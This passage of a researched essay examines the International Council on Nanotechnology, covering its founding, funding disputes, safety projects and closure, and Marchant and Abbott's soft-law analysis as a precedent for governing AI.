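# The International Council on Nanotechnology as a precedent for multistakeholder AI consortia

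## What was ICON, and why was it set up?

The International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON) was an organisation at Rice University in Houston, Texas, that brought together companies, government agencies, academics and non-profit groups to address the possible health and environmental risks of very small manufactured materials. It first met in October 2004. It published information and guidance for some years before it closed, but had no power to compel anyone to follow it. Legal scholars, chiefly Gary Marchant and Kenneth Abbott, studied ICON as one attempt to govern a new technology without legislation, and Marchant has since drawn on the nanotechnology record in writing about artificial intelligence.

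They call this kind of governance soft law, meaning standards, codes, guidelines and similar instruments that set expectations for conduct but that governments cannot directly enforce. Hard law means statutes and regulations, which governments can enforce. ICON was also a multistakeholder body, an organisation in which companies, governments, civil society and often academics all take part. Civil society organisations are non-profit groups, such as environmental or consumer organisations, that are independent of government and business. How multistakeholder ICON really was depends mostly on the part these groups played, which was already in dispute by the day of the first meeting.

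### The materials and what was known about them

An engineered nanomaterial is a material deliberately made with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a typical virus measures about 100 nanometres. At that size, a substance's colour, conductivity, magnetism or reactivity can change. Titanium dioxide is an opaque white powder in bulk, but nanoscale particles of it are transparent and still block ultraviolet light, so sunscreen makers wanted them. Hood (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, also found engineered nanoparticles on sale in tyres, sporting goods and stain-resistant clothing. By then, a Mitsubishi plant in Japan was making fullerenes by the ton. Fullerenes are hollow cages of carbon atoms, and the best known is the sixty-atom "buckyball".

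The change in properties that made the materials useful also made their safety hard to judge from the toxicology of the same substances in bulk. The most relevant research was on ultrafine particles, such as those in diesel exhaust, which are often far more toxic than larger ones. Nobody knew how closely engineered particles would follow that pattern, partly because they tend to clump, and a clump may behave in the lung like a much bigger particle.

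Hood described the few experiments that existed. Günter Oberdörster of the University of Rochester had shown that inhaled nanoparticles accumulate in the noses, lungs and brains of rats. Chiu-Wing Lam of NASA put a suspension of carbon nanotubes directly into the lungs of mice, which developed granulomas, lesions that can interfere with the uptake of oxygen. David Warheit of the chemical company DuPont ran a similar experiment on rats, and 15 percent of those given the highest dose suffocated because clumps of nanotubes blocked their airways. The two lung studies established that nanotubes were biologically active, but left open how dangerous they were in a factory, because no worker would take them in that way.

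In the experiment that reached the newspapers, Eva Oberdörster at Southern Methodist University exposed largemouth bass to fairly high doses of fullerenes in water for 48 hours and found oxidative stress, a sign of inflammation, in their brains. Oberdörster called the result "a yellow light, not a red one". Oberdörster and researchers from Rice, which had supplied the fullerenes, later discovered that some of the toxic solvent used to help the fullerenes mix with water was still trapped inside the clusters, which may have confounded the finding. A Rice group under the chemist Vicki Colvin reported in August 2004 that attaching chemical groups to the surface of a buckyball sharply reduced its toxicity to cells in culture. That was good news for manufacturers, but it also meant that a buckyball's toxicity depended on its coating, so each coating might need its own tests.

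Colvin had told the US President's science advisers in March that there was "no consensus" among scientists on the safety of these materials, according to AIP's *President's S&T Council Briefed on Nanotechnology Issues* (2004). Part of the reason was that little of the federal money for nanotechnology went to safety research. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates US federal spending in the field, had a budget of $961 million for 2004. Physics Today's *Scholars probe nanotechnology's promise and its potential problems* put the share for research on health and the environment at 11 percent. But between 2000 and 2004 the initiative spent only about 0.5 percent of its budget on the implications of engineered nanoparticles, so the 11 percent probably includes a good deal of work on beneficial uses, such as cancer treatments and water filters.

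### The fear of another GM food

Companies also worried about how the public would react. In the late 1990s, European supermarkets had dropped genetically modified ingredients and governments had stopped approving new modified crops, regardless of the scientific evidence on their safety. People in nanotechnology talked about this constantly. Colvin told Physics Today that the industry behind modified crops had "belittled the concerns of the people", and gave a talk in Washington on how nanotechnology might avoid going from "wow" to "yuck". The programme, the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology and the Environment*, paired the talk with a lecture on the "Frankenfood" debate. At a 2004 congress in Munich, where Greenpeace spoke to the delegates, European industry leaders agreed that it might be wiser to join environmental groups than to fight them, Chemistry World reported.

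Nanotechnology already faced organised opposition. In August 2002 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had played a key role in the campaign against genetically modified crops, called for a worldwide moratorium on research into engineered nanomaterials and their sale until protocols existed to protect workers. Two years later, ETC Group (2004) pointed out that no regulation anywhere explicitly targeted nanotechnology products, although hundreds were already on the market. US regulators mostly thought that their existing rules would do. Semiconductor Digest's *As nanotech grows, leaders grapple with public fear and misperception* (2004) reported that leaders at the American nanotechnology trade association's annual conference in May 2004 were trying to work out how to answer critics, with a film of Michael Crichton's nanotechnology horror novel *Prey* on the way.

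### From CBEN to ICON

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had founded the Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology (CBEN) at Rice in 2001, as one of its first six centres for nanoscale science and engineering. CBEN originally worked on applications, such as gold nanoshells to treat cancer and membranes to clean polluted water. Colvin, who directed the centre, and the environmental engineer Mark Wiesner soon began to speak publicly about harms as well, and Wiesner brought up DDT, Freon and asbestos.

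Many of their colleagues were furious. They argued that raising the question would frighten the public and cost the field its funding, and that testing for toxicity was a job for companies and regulators. Colvin answered that failing to study the risks would bring on the backlash they feared. This argument was persuasive for chemists and companies, but it rested on two different dangers, one to people and the environment and the other to nanotechnology as an enterprise. ICON took on both concerns, and its critics focused on the second.

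NSF expected its centres to work with industry, and CBEN's early industrial sponsors encouraged the centre to create ICON. They wanted a way to talk with the groups that nanotechnology might affect and with those already active in the debate. Kristen Kulinowski, CBEN's executive director for education and policy, became ICON's director. The founding sponsors were DuPont, Procter and Gamble, Intel, L'Oréal, Mitsubishi with its fullerene business Frontier Carbon, and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Most of them made or used nanomaterials or could expect to. Swiss Re had a different interest, since reinsurers cover part of the claims when a material turns out to cause widespread harm, as asbestos did.

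ICON's stated aim was to find and deal with risks before they became real problems. Chin's *Nanotech Environmental Activist Shenanigans*, a column by an investor in the field that November responding to a Washington Post report, adds that the council meant to fund research quickly and advise governments on how best to regulate new substances. The ambition seems to have narrowed with time. The Wilson Center's *Workshop Brings Together Scientists to Discuss Engineered Nanomaterials and Human Health Hazards*, a notice of a workshop that ICON co-sponsored in April 2006, describes the mission as to "assess, communicate, and reduce" the risks. By 2008, in a press release on Nanowerk, the mission was to "develop and communicate" information, and any reduction in risk would depend on how others used it.

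### Who paid and who decided

ICON started with $500,000 in donations from industry, which Chin does not break down by company. NSF added a supplementary grant, and an NSF award later supported a series of workshops on research needs, as Nanowerk reported. Companies remained the main source of funding.

*International Council on Nanotechnology*, an undated directory entry, lists thirteen American partners of ICON. Five come from business: Intel, Lockheed Martin, the nanotube maker Unidym, the law firm Bracewell & Giuliani and the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. Three are government bodies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the NNI and Sandia National Laboratories, and three are universities, Michigan, Rochester and North Carolina State. The other two, Consumers Union and the Foresight Institute, are non-profit groups.

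How these members reached decisions is much harder to establish. ICON's entry in the directory of Nanotechnology Now describes it as a network of scholars, industrialists, officials and "public interest advocates" who share information and perspectives. The NNI's account of its international work gives ICON's mission and kinds of activity. Neither gives a voting rule, a division of seats between the sectors, or whether companies that paid had more say than members that did not. The worry about industry influence depends on those details, because an organisation funded entirely by companies can still give them a minority of votes, and one with a balanced membership can still let its sponsors choose the projects.

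ICON described itself as technically driven and ruled out advocacy and commercial activity, but it did not apply the rule against advocacy very strictly. In 2007 the EPA held a public meeting on its planned stewardship programme, under which companies would report data on their nanoscale materials. Kulinowski spoke there for the council and, according to ICON's own blog, called on the agency to build a publicly accessible database of what it collected. Asking a regulator to publish data is advocacy by most definitions, though mild, and ICON took care to say that the request held whether reporting was voluntary or mandatory. Consumers Union made its own statement at the same meeting, so a place in ICON evidently did not stop a group from speaking for itself.

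### The groups that stayed away

On 28 October 2004, the day of the first meeting, the Washington Post reported that three environmental organisations had turned down invitations to join. Chin relays their reasons. Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) said that the group's "heart is in the right place" but feared that industry, which was funding it, would heavily influence it. Scott Walsh of Environmental Defense had similar concerns and planned to attend only to listen. Pat Mooney, who led the ETC Group, thought the tone was "How can we convince society we're nice guys?"

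Staff of both Environmental Defense and the ETC Group attended the launch, but attendance did not make either group a member. An ETC Group representative, whom Chin does not name, asked the council to take their name off the membership list, complaining that it seemed more interested in "easing public jitters" than in the risks themselves. *Planet Earth calling Houston*, a Soft Machines blog post from the same weeks, describes the ETC Group as "withdrawing" from ICON. The two accounts probably describe the same event, but neither makes clear whether the group had first agreed to join or ICON had listed it too early.

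Mooney also objected that a council with Mitsubishi from Japan and L'Oréal from France was not international when it left out two-thirds of the globe and most of the world's poor. ICON drew its members from countries with a lot of nanotechnology research, so the complaint was accurate, and adding similar sponsors would not have answered it. A post on Soft Machines, which generally had little sympathy for the ETC Group, called the group's decision entirely reasonable. The post also mocked the word "International" and said that an agenda of nanoparticle toxicity and regulation missed most of nanotechnology's possible effects on society.

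The ETC Group also wanted official rules, which ICON, a company-funded body for sharing information, had no power to make. It had proposed an international convention, with a new body that could accept or reject whole technologies. In the meantime, it was willing to deal with governments. In June 2004 Mooney had called a meeting of the nanotechnology programmes of 25 countries "a very encouraging sign", and he told Hood that the group would drop its call for a moratorium in any country that adopted nano-specific laboratory protocols.

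Neither Chin nor the blog posts of the time include a reply from ICON to the charge about its funding. The surviving defence is Chin's own, that companies have to show their products are safe or nobody will buy them, and that the council would surely have accepted money from elsewhere if the activists had raised any. The second point is a guess. The first is fair as far as it goes, but a company profits when customers believe a product is safe, which is slightly different from the product being safe. The critics were complaining about this difference.

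Harper, in *Thanks, but No Thanks*, blamed the order in which ICON had done things. He wrote that it should have involved environmental groups from the beginning, and that inviting them after it had collected donations from the companies with the most to lose had made them "rightly suspicious". This seems the most useful of the criticisms, since the founders could easily have changed the order. An earlier invitation would probably have done more to persuade Environmental Defense and NRDC, which said they were worried about influence, than to persuade the ETC Group.

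The two organisations' later actions support that reading. Environmental Defense co-sponsored the April 2006 workshop with ICON. *Meeting Report* (Balbus, Maynard and colleagues, 2007), the workshop's report on hazard testing, lists among its authors Colvin and Kulinowski, two people from Environmental Defense, and Sass of NRDC, who had declined to join. Environmental Defense also entered a separate partnership with DuPont, one of ICON's founding sponsors, to write a framework for assessing the risks of nanomaterials. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* recounts that Environmental Defense signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for information about DuPont's actual production processes, and that no other company or campaign group could join the discussions. Environmental Defense therefore had no objection to working with industry, or with ICON's staff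 on a defined scientific task, but none of this shows that it ever became a member of ICON.

The two non-profit groups among the American partners were quite different from the three that refused. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, was an independent watchdog with a record of testing products. The Foresight Institute existed largely to promote nanotechnology, and a post on its website after one ICON meeting in Houston, *CBEN near term nanotech for health and environment*, praised the host's research highly. The list includes no environmental organisation, but it is undated and covers only the United States, so one may have belonged at another time or joined from another country.

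## What did ICON produce, and why did it stop?

ICON's first project was a public catalogue of research on whether nanomaterials cause harm, a project that neither its sponsors nor its critics had much reason to oppose. It then paid for a survey of how companies handled nanomaterials, held workshops on what scientists still needed to find out, and built an online guide to safe handling.

### The database and the Virtual Journal

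Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had begun the database for a chemical industry board on nanotechnology. ICON took it over in spring 2005 and put it online that August. The database covered environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, and held citations, abstracts and links but not the papers. ICON added records every week and in 2007 gave the database a more readable front end, the Virtual Journal of Nanotechnology Environment, Health and Safety. A later tool let users chart trends in the research.

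Kulinowski reported in *Nanoinformatics Resources for Nano Environmental, Health and Safety* that the journal, a specialist bibliography with 4,500 records at the time, received about 2,000 visits a month. ICON's whole site received 6,000 visits a month, and its mailing list reached 1,100 people in 41 countries. Some of the database's users were other researchers. A page hosted by the NBER, an American economics research organisation, lists it as a source of data. ICON also analysed the database and found that studies of workplace exposure lagged well behind studies of toxicity.

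But a journalist or a factory manager can't tell from a list of papers which ones to believe. ICON had once thought it could judge that itself, and it wrote a few background papers on disputed topics. In 2009 it left the judging to its readers, who could now rate any paper from one to five stars and add a comment. Some prominent academics warned that this would end in anonymous mudslinging, while supporters hoped that outsiders would at last see what experts thought of a literature that varied widely in quality.

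After nearly nine months, users had rated only 33 of more than 3,800 papers and left 19 comments, according to the blog of the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON). The comments were mostly civil and specific. Scientists hardly used the comment functions of the big medical and biological publishers either, but the lack of participation probably hurt ICON more. Lay readers needed expert interpretation, and a council that relied on company money would have had trouble offering it on its own authority.

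### The survey of workplaces

ICON's members wanted to write guidelines for handling nanomaterials, but soon realised that hardly anyone had documented existing workplace practices. ICON invited bids for a study in late 2005 and chose a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the following March (Gallessich, 2006, *First Comprehensive Survey of Nanotechnology Safety Practices*). Four master's students did the research as a group thesis, working with a doctoral student in sociology and supervised by faculty from environmental science, management, sociology and anthropology.

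Gerritzen, Huang and colleagues began their *Review of Safety Practices in the Nanotechnology Industry* (2006) by examining earlier efforts. Nobody had systematically recorded practices across different kinds of workplaces and countries, and some existing documents were not public, according to *ICON Report Finds Nanotech Policies Lacking* (2006).

For the second phase, reported in *A Review of Current Practices in the Nanotechnology Industry*, Gerritzen, Huang and colleagues (2006) invited 337 companies and laboratories to answer questions by telephone, on the web or in writing. Sixty-four (19 percent) responded, and four in five of these were companies. The respondents had headquarters in 14 countries, with 25 in the United States and 15 in Japan.

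ICON was more closely tied to this sample than a sponsor usually is. It approved the questionnaire before the interviews began. Four respondents were ICON members, ICON members referred another 13, and a Japanese member translated the questionnaire and collected 14 more responses through a trade network. In all, nearly half the respondents came through ICON. The researchers made no site visits and had to take every answer on trust. All of this probably made the industry look more careful than it was, because a firm with a good safety programme has more reason to talk about it. Two organisations declined, saying their programmes were not developed enough to share, and another feared that the research would lead to unnecessary regulation.

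Gerritzen and colleagues reported that organisations generally believed their nanomaterials posed special risks and said they were running safety programmes designed for them. Yet their equipment, clean-up methods and waste disposal differed little from ordinary practice with chemicals. Some based their precautions on the bulk form of the substance or on the solvent it came in, neither of which is a reliable guide to the nanomaterial's risks.

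The journal version of the survey casts doubt on the first half of that finding. *Health and Safety Practices in the Nanomaterials Workplace* (Conti, Killpack and colleagues, 2008) added 18 organisations in Asia, most of them Chinese respondents whose answers had arrived too late for the report, bringing the sample to 82. Of these, 35 saw no special risk in their materials, 25 described one and 12 did not know. Even if all 25 were among the original 64 organisations, only 39 percent of that group described a risk. Unless the researchers had reclassified some answers, the 2006 summary overstated how worried the industry was.

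The larger sample also shows a mismatch between what organisations said and what they did, but of a different kind. Fifty-seven organisations, or 70 percent, reported a nano-specific safety programme or training, although 19 of them saw no special risk. Their programmes mostly consisted of gloves, eye protection, respirators and ventilation, which most respondents chose by the usual rules of chemical hygiene or by cost. Measures that took more effort were much rarer. Of the 78 organisations that answered the question about air monitoring, 53 did not monitor for nanoparticles, and 44 of the 57 with programmes had no special procedure for nanomaterial waste. Organisations that monitored the air were more likely to describe a risk (14 of 25) than those that did not (10 of 53).

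Some of the practices were odd or unsafe. A few respondents switched off their fume hood fans when handling dry powder, to avoid losing expensive material, and relied on the glass shield to protect the worker. Four monitored the air with instruments that cannot measure nanoparticles. One advised employees who had inhaled particles to consume milk and unrefined sugar, a remedy that had some support from experiments on rats.

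Most organisations that reported obstacles to doing better blamed a lack of useful information and consistent guidelines, which ICON could hope to fix. It should have been less hopeful about organisations with nobody in charge of safety, since they had nobody to read the guidelines. None of the nine organisations that lacked both a general safety programme and safety staff had a programme for nanomaterials, compared with 46 of the 60 that had both.

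The survey was probably ICON's most useful research. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety, had helped to plan it. NIOSH's director said the survey would inform the institute's own recommendations. UC Santa Barbara later revised the questionnaire for a new survey aimed at 500 companies.

### The research agenda

If every coating needed its own tests, the testing would never end. The alternative was a computer model that could predict a particle's effects on living things from its properties. Colvin called building one the "grand challenge" and thought it might take ten years. In 2007, ICON held two workshops with more than 70 experts from 13 countries to identify the research needed to build such a model, Nanowerk reported.

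The US National Institutes of Health hosted the first workshop in January, in Bethesda, Maryland. Participants discussed how to sort nanomaterials into classes, and whether the properties that scientists already measured were enough to predict biological effects. They asked for ways to track how a particle changes over its life, for quick screening tests, and for studies of the dose that reaches the body. Swiss Re, one of ICON's founding sponsors, hosted the second workshop, on predictive models, near Zurich in June. Participants in the two workshops identified 26 research needs for prediction and six for managing risk, and set goals for two, five and ten years.

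ICON and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies published the results on 1 May 2008 at the Wilson Center in Washington, which housed the project. *International Council on Nanotechnology Launches Global Research Needs Assessment* (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, 2008) lists Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund among the speakers. His organisation had declined to join ICON in 2004, so ICON could evidently still engage a sceptic on scientific questions. Some of the praise came from within ICON. Andrew Maynard, who called such broad participation essential, was the project's chief science adviser and also sat on ICON's executive committee.

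Sally Tinkle of the National Institutes of Health said that the report "can inform the federal strategy". ICON had almost no research budget, so it could only hope that agencies would pay for the items on its list.

In March 2009 a third workshop, with 57 experts from the United States, Europe and Australia, covered the environment. Its sessions on waste were fairly new, and the Santa Barbara survey had shown that few companies had thought about the subject. Much of the rest was familiar. Participants again asked for standard test methods and shared reference materials, and Kulinowski remarked in the International Council on Nanotechnology's *Advancing Eco-Responsible Nanotechnology* on "how little has changed" since the first report. It was early to judge a ten-year plan, but everything else depended on these methods and materials, and ICON could not produce them through workshops.

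### The GoodNanoGuide

The survey had shown that companies wanted practical advice, and a conference on workplace safety in Cincinnati in December 2006 challenged the field to provide it. ICON and several partners responded with the GoodNanoGuide, a wiki of good practices for handling nanomaterials, which they began in late 2008. Nanowerk's *International Council on Nanotechnology launches GoodNanoGuide to share best practices* (2009) gives 1 June 2009 as the date a test version opened to the public. ICON's *GoodNanoGuide Shares Best Practices* lists only Canadian funders besides ICON itself, among them Industry Canada and NanoQuebec.

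The guide had three levels. The basic one introduced nanotechnology and its vocabulary, the intermediate one was a reference manual on occupational health, and the expert one held detailed protocols for particular tasks, with a matrix for finding them. Anyone could read all of it without registering. Registered community members could comment, but only "expert providers" approved by the guide's implementation committee could write or edit.

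The GoodNanoGuide was a compromise between Wikipedia and a professional journal. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the organisers chose a wiki because practitioners know a lot that they will never write up for a journal, and because a wiki can keep up with new findings. They restricted editing so that beginners could trust what they read. The guide could therefore grow only as fast as approved experts volunteered to write for it, and experts were already doing little unpaid work for the rating system.

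The launch went well. Kulinowski presented the guide to about 1,000 safety professionals at the American Industrial Hygiene Association's annual meeting in Toronto, and visits to the site jumped. Yet the guide was still a beta version in 2012, according to *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012), which noted significant interest, measured by visitors. Visits can show that people were looking for advice, but not whether anyone's workplace became safer.

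That first summer, doctors in China reported that seven women had fallen ill, two of them fatally, after months of spraying a plastic paste in a closed room. The doctors found particles of about 30 nanometres in the women's lungs and blamed the particles for the illness. Kulinowski found the evidence persuasive but thought it unclear what the particles were made of, and whether they or other chemicals in the mixture had done the damage. On ICON's blog, she called the accident just the kind that the guide was meant to prevent, and pointed to the guide's page on spraying, which recommends ventilation first and protective equipment second.

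The advice was right, but the room's ventilator had been broken for five months before the symptoms began, and the women had only cotton gauze masks, which they wore occasionally. An employer who leaves a ventilator broken that long is unlikely to consult a wiki on nanomaterials. The nine organisations in the survey that had no safety staff presented the same problem. The GoodNanoGuide could help people who already wanted to be careful, but ICON could only try to persuade the others.

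### How ICON ended

By March 2011 Kulinowski was worried about money. In a talk at Arizona State University that month, she listed the strengths of the enterprise as its "extraordinary level of collaboration among stakeholder groups", industry's intellectual and financial engagement, and its projects on predictive modelling and environmental design. The weaknesses she gave were that reliance on industry funds reduced its credibility with some stakeholders and that the model was hard to sustain in a weak economy. Abbott and colleagues print this as an assessment of the GoodNanoGuide, but much of it fits ICON as a whole better. The workshops covered modelling and environmental design, and the guide's outside funders were Canadian bodies with public missions, not nanomaterial companies.

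ICON's own director was now conceding the first weakness, which the Natural Resources Defense Council had raised as an objection in 2004. But refusing the money might not have saved ICON. The Responsible NanoCode, a British code of conduct from the same years, took no money from businesses involved in commercial nanotechnology, to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Abbott and colleagues, it languished for lack of funds when the recession cut public and charitable giving.

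ICON's last known activity was on 8 November 2011, when it released the slides of a training course on nanomaterials and occupational health. Posts to the blog had already stopped in 2010. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace regulator, had funded the course through a grant. Kulinowski's team won the grant in 2010 as one of 16 successful applicants out of 168, and received the largest award of the round. ICON could therefore still compete for federal money, but the grant covered only one year and one product. It did not replace sponsors who would pay for an office and staff.

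ICON seems never to have announced that it was closing. The National Nanotechnology Initiative still described it in the present tense on a web page archived in January 2017, but the entry mostly repeats ICON's old mission statement and reports no recent work. The GoodNanoGuide's move to nanoHUB, an online platform for nanotechnology researchers, is a better clue. The guide had moved by December 2014, when eLCOSH's *The GoodNanoGuide* (2014) listed its new address. ICON therefore probably stopped working between the end of 2011 and the end of 2014, more likely early in that period than late.

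The only direct testimony about why ICON stopped is Kulinowski's remark about the economy, which she made while ICON was still running. The timing suggests another possible cause, the end of funding for ICON's parent centre, CBEN. CBEN administered ICON, and Kulinowski worked for both. The National Science Foundation funds such centres for a limited term, and CBEN turned ten in 2011, so its grant was probably at or near its end. If so, ICON would have lost its administrative home and perhaps its director's salary while companies were cutting back. Nothing links Colvin's later move from Rice to Brown University to ICON's closure.

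ICON may also have become less necessary to its sponsors. In 2004 it had few rivals. By 2012 NIOSH had a practical guide to nanomaterials in the workplace, the International Organization for Standardization had published 23 nanotechnology standards, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was running its own database and testing programme. A company that wanted advice on safe handling, or a say in future standards, could get either elsewhere. This is a guess about the sponsors' motives, but it would explain why they let ICON lapse without an obvious quarrel.

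The GoodNanoGuide continued after ICON ended. Stacey Harper of Oregon State University took over as host, in partnership with nanoHUB, and the site was still online in October 2024. No one seems to have taken over the database, which had depended on someone at Rice adding new papers each week to stay useful. ICON's old web pages now survive mainly as archived copies.

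## What did Marchant and Abbott conclude, and how was it carried over to AI?

Marchant and Abbott, both law professors at Arizona State University, examined the GoodNanoGuide more closely than any other part of ICON. With Elizabeth Corley, a colleague in public policy, they included the guide in a comparison of eleven soft-law schemes for nanotechnology. They did not assess ICON's database, workshops or survey, so their conclusions apply directly to an unfinished wiki and only indirectly to ICON.

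### Eleven schemes and a triangle

The eleven schemes were all voluntary but otherwise had little in common. They included a workplace guide from NIOSH, technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a European Commission code of conduct for researchers, and the risk framework that Environmental Defense wrote with DuPont. The Foresight Institute's guidelines mostly dealt with hypothetical self-replicating machines.

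To sort the schemes, Abbott and colleagues used the governance triangle, a diagram Abbott had devised with Duncan Snidal. Its corners stand for states, firms and civil society organisations. The larger a group's share in creating and running a scheme, the closer the scheme lies to that group's corner. A scheme run by one kind of actor goes in a corner, one shared by two kinds goes along a side, and one involving all three goes in the middle. Abbott and colleagues estimated these shares by judgement and warned readers not to treat the positions as precise.

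The European Commission wrote and administers its code alone, so the code sits in the state corner. The framework by Environmental Defense and DuPont lies on the side between firms and civil society. The GoodNanoGuide is in the central zone because ICON included government, industry and non-governmental organisations in its deliberations. The only other scheme in that zone is the Responsible NanoCode, the British code that ran short of money.

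This placement is reasonable but a little generous to ICON. The evidence cited for it is ICON's own "About" page, and a group can take part in deliberations without having much control over the result. Companies supplied most of ICON's money, and three of the best-known environmental critics had declined to join. A university ran ICON, and the triangle has no corner for universities.

According to Abbott and colleagues, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, has an assembly with economic, social and environmental chambers. The chambers have equal voting power, and each is divided evenly between developed and developing countries. A similar arrangement would have answered much of the ETC Group's complaint that ICON left out most of the world, but there is nothing like it in ICON's published descriptions.

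Most of the eleven schemes lay in the half of the triangle nearer to firms. The authors attributed this to companies having more money, expertise and organisation than anyone else, which lets them start their own schemes and makes them hard to exclude from other people's.

### What the schemes left undone

Abbott and colleagues divided regulation into five tasks: getting an issue onto the agenda, negotiating standards, promoting their use, monitoring whether anyone follows them, and enforcing them. All eleven schemes had helped put issues on the agenda. Several had adopted standards, but few actively promoted them, and none made significant provision for monitoring or gave companies a strong incentive to comply. One European certification scheme, CENARIOS, promised audits by an outside firm, but it had shown no public sign of activity since 2008.

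Many of the commitments were also shallow. The Commission's code called for research to be safe, ethical and good for sustainable development, and it's hard to imagine a laboratory admitting that it fell short. The framework by Environmental Defense and DuPont gave far more detailed steps but let each company choose its own safety target. The GoodNanoGuide gave concrete advice on particular tasks, but it was less like a rule than the codes were, because it offered good practices that readers could choose whether to follow.

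ICON's 2006 survey of workplaces gives some idea of what monitoring might have involved. But it came before the guide, so it could not show whether ICON's advice had changed anyone's practice.

Marchant and Abbott called the overall record "mixed". That seems too favorable, since by their own account few of the schemes were well placed to do much for the safe development of nanotechnology.

### The EPA's voluntary programme

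Of these schemes, the EPA's stewardship programme, for which Kulinowski had requested a public database, had the clearest results because the agency could count who took part. The EPA began developing it in 2006, launched it in January 2008 and ended it in December 2009. In the basic part, it asked companies to report what they already knew about their nanoscale materials, and in the in-depth part, it asked them to produce new data.

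Thirty-one companies joined the basic part and reported on 132 materials, but only four joined the in-depth part. About 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale in the United States went unreported. Many of the reports contained no data on hazard or exposure, and many companies claimed confidentiality for some of what they sent, so even a public database would have had gaps. The EPA said it had learned a good deal from the submissions, but it concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily and returned to more traditional ways of gathering data.

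Abbott and colleagues collected explanations from people in industry and government, many of them at a 2011 conference. Companies saw little to gain from taking part and worried that a report might draw the attention of regulators, activists or journalists. They did not know how the EPA would use the data, and some did not want to describe their products as nanotechnology at all. The EPA did not know which companies handled nanomaterials, so it could not ask them.

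ICON avoided these problems with the GoodNanoGuide by asking almost nothing of its readers, but this also meant that ICON learned nothing about the companies that used the guide.

Abbott and colleagues discuss the "shadow of the state", the threat of binding regulation if voluntary measures fail, which gives firms a reason to take part. The best evidence in their comparison that this threat changes firms' behaviour comes from a small industry group, the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon. The EPA had adopted a policy that required a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, a potentially large expense. Twelve companies formed the consortium in March 2010, three months after the voluntary programme closed, and by April 2011 they had sent the agency a proposed agreement for testing a representative set of materials.

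These companies had a narrow interest in cheaper tests, and in 2012 it was too early to say whether the plan would work. Still, they organised themselves within about a year and offered to produce data that the EPA had failed to get through voluntary requests.

A regulator needs to know a fair amount about a risk before it can credibly threaten to regulate it, and the EPA had set up its voluntary programme largely because it lacked that knowledge. A threat can also spoil the cooperative atmosphere that makes voluntary schemes attractive. Private schemes have an even weaker threat of regulation behind them, and ICON had hardly any. A company that left ICON would have saved its contribution without facing any new rule as a result.

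### Why they still wanted soft law

Despite this record, Marchant and Abbott concluded that soft law would have to work alongside traditional regulation permanently, because nanotechnology moved too fast and took too many forms for traditional regulation to manage alone. They wanted public authorities to help create better soft-law schemes and strengthen the existing ones.

Marchant and Abbott's argument depends much more on the weakness of hard law than on any success of soft law. The argument could still be right, since soft law may be the best option available even if it works poorly. But the eleven schemes support their criticisms better than their remedy. The better models they mention mostly come from outside nanotechnology and depend on a government or a market to supply the reward. For example, a former EPA programme gave good performers fewer inspections and faster permits.

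Marchant and Abbott (2013), in *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance through "soft law" approaches*, applied similar reasoning internationally. Developed countries were all working on the technology and its oversight at the same time, so they had an unusual chance to coordinate before their rules diverged. International bodies can rarely bind states or companies, so soft law is the obvious instrument. Marchant and Abbott described the effects so far as "inconsistent and limited", but thought the experience was a useful precedent for other emerging technologies. The article's abstract mentions neither ICON nor AI.

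### Marchant's case for AI

Marchant applied the argument to AI without Abbott in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), partly in response to calls for AI regulation from Elon Musk and others. The paper does not name ICON, and it mentions Abbott only in a footnote, as co-author of an earlier article on nanotechnology.

The central idea is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law meant to govern it. Marchant added that AI cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, and that some of its risks, such as mass unemployment or a future superintelligence, fall outside any existing regulator's authority. Governments are also reluctant to restrict a technology in which they compete with one another. Soft law can take effect sooner, change more easily and apply across borders.

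The nanotechnology record supports only part of this. The EPA's modest programme took about two years to develop, and the GoodNanoGuide was still a test version more than three years after work on it began. Voluntary schemes avoid formal rulemaking, but their organisers still have to raise money, agree on the content and persuade people to join.

Marchant acknowledged soft law's other weaknesses. Only responsible companies comply, the wording is often vague, and some schemes exist mainly to make it look as if someone is dealing with a problem. Marchant called soft law "a second best solution" and compared it to democracy in Winston Churchill's remark about the worst form of government except for all the others. Marchant repeats the comparison in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*.

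The proposed remedy for weak compliance was indirect enforcement by institutions that already have some power over AI developers. Insurers could demand a risk management programme before they sell liability cover. Funders could require grant recipients to follow a code of conduct, and journals could refuse papers from researchers who ignore good practice. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, could act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it. Courts could treat a private standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) later expanded the idea into thirteen measures.

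The Trade Commission's power seems the strongest of these, because it turns a voluntary promise into one a government can enforce. But it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible. The other measures depend on the insurer, funder or journal caring enough to check.

Marchant's paper uses nanotechnology as a direct precedent for only one mechanism, insurance. Some nanotechnology insurers had reportedly made cover conditional on risk management. The fuller history in Tournas and Bowman's *AI Insurance* (2021) is less encouraging than their conclusion that insurers will be pivotal for AI. Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London published early reports on the risks, but insurers mostly kept their existing policies with minor changes. Lexington Insurance launched a special policy for makers of nanomaterials in 2010 but no longer appears to offer it. Tournas and Bowman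 don't describe a case in which an insurer made a manufacturer behave more safely. They also note that an Arizona State database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI contained none from insurers.

### A coordinating committee, and ICON in a footnote

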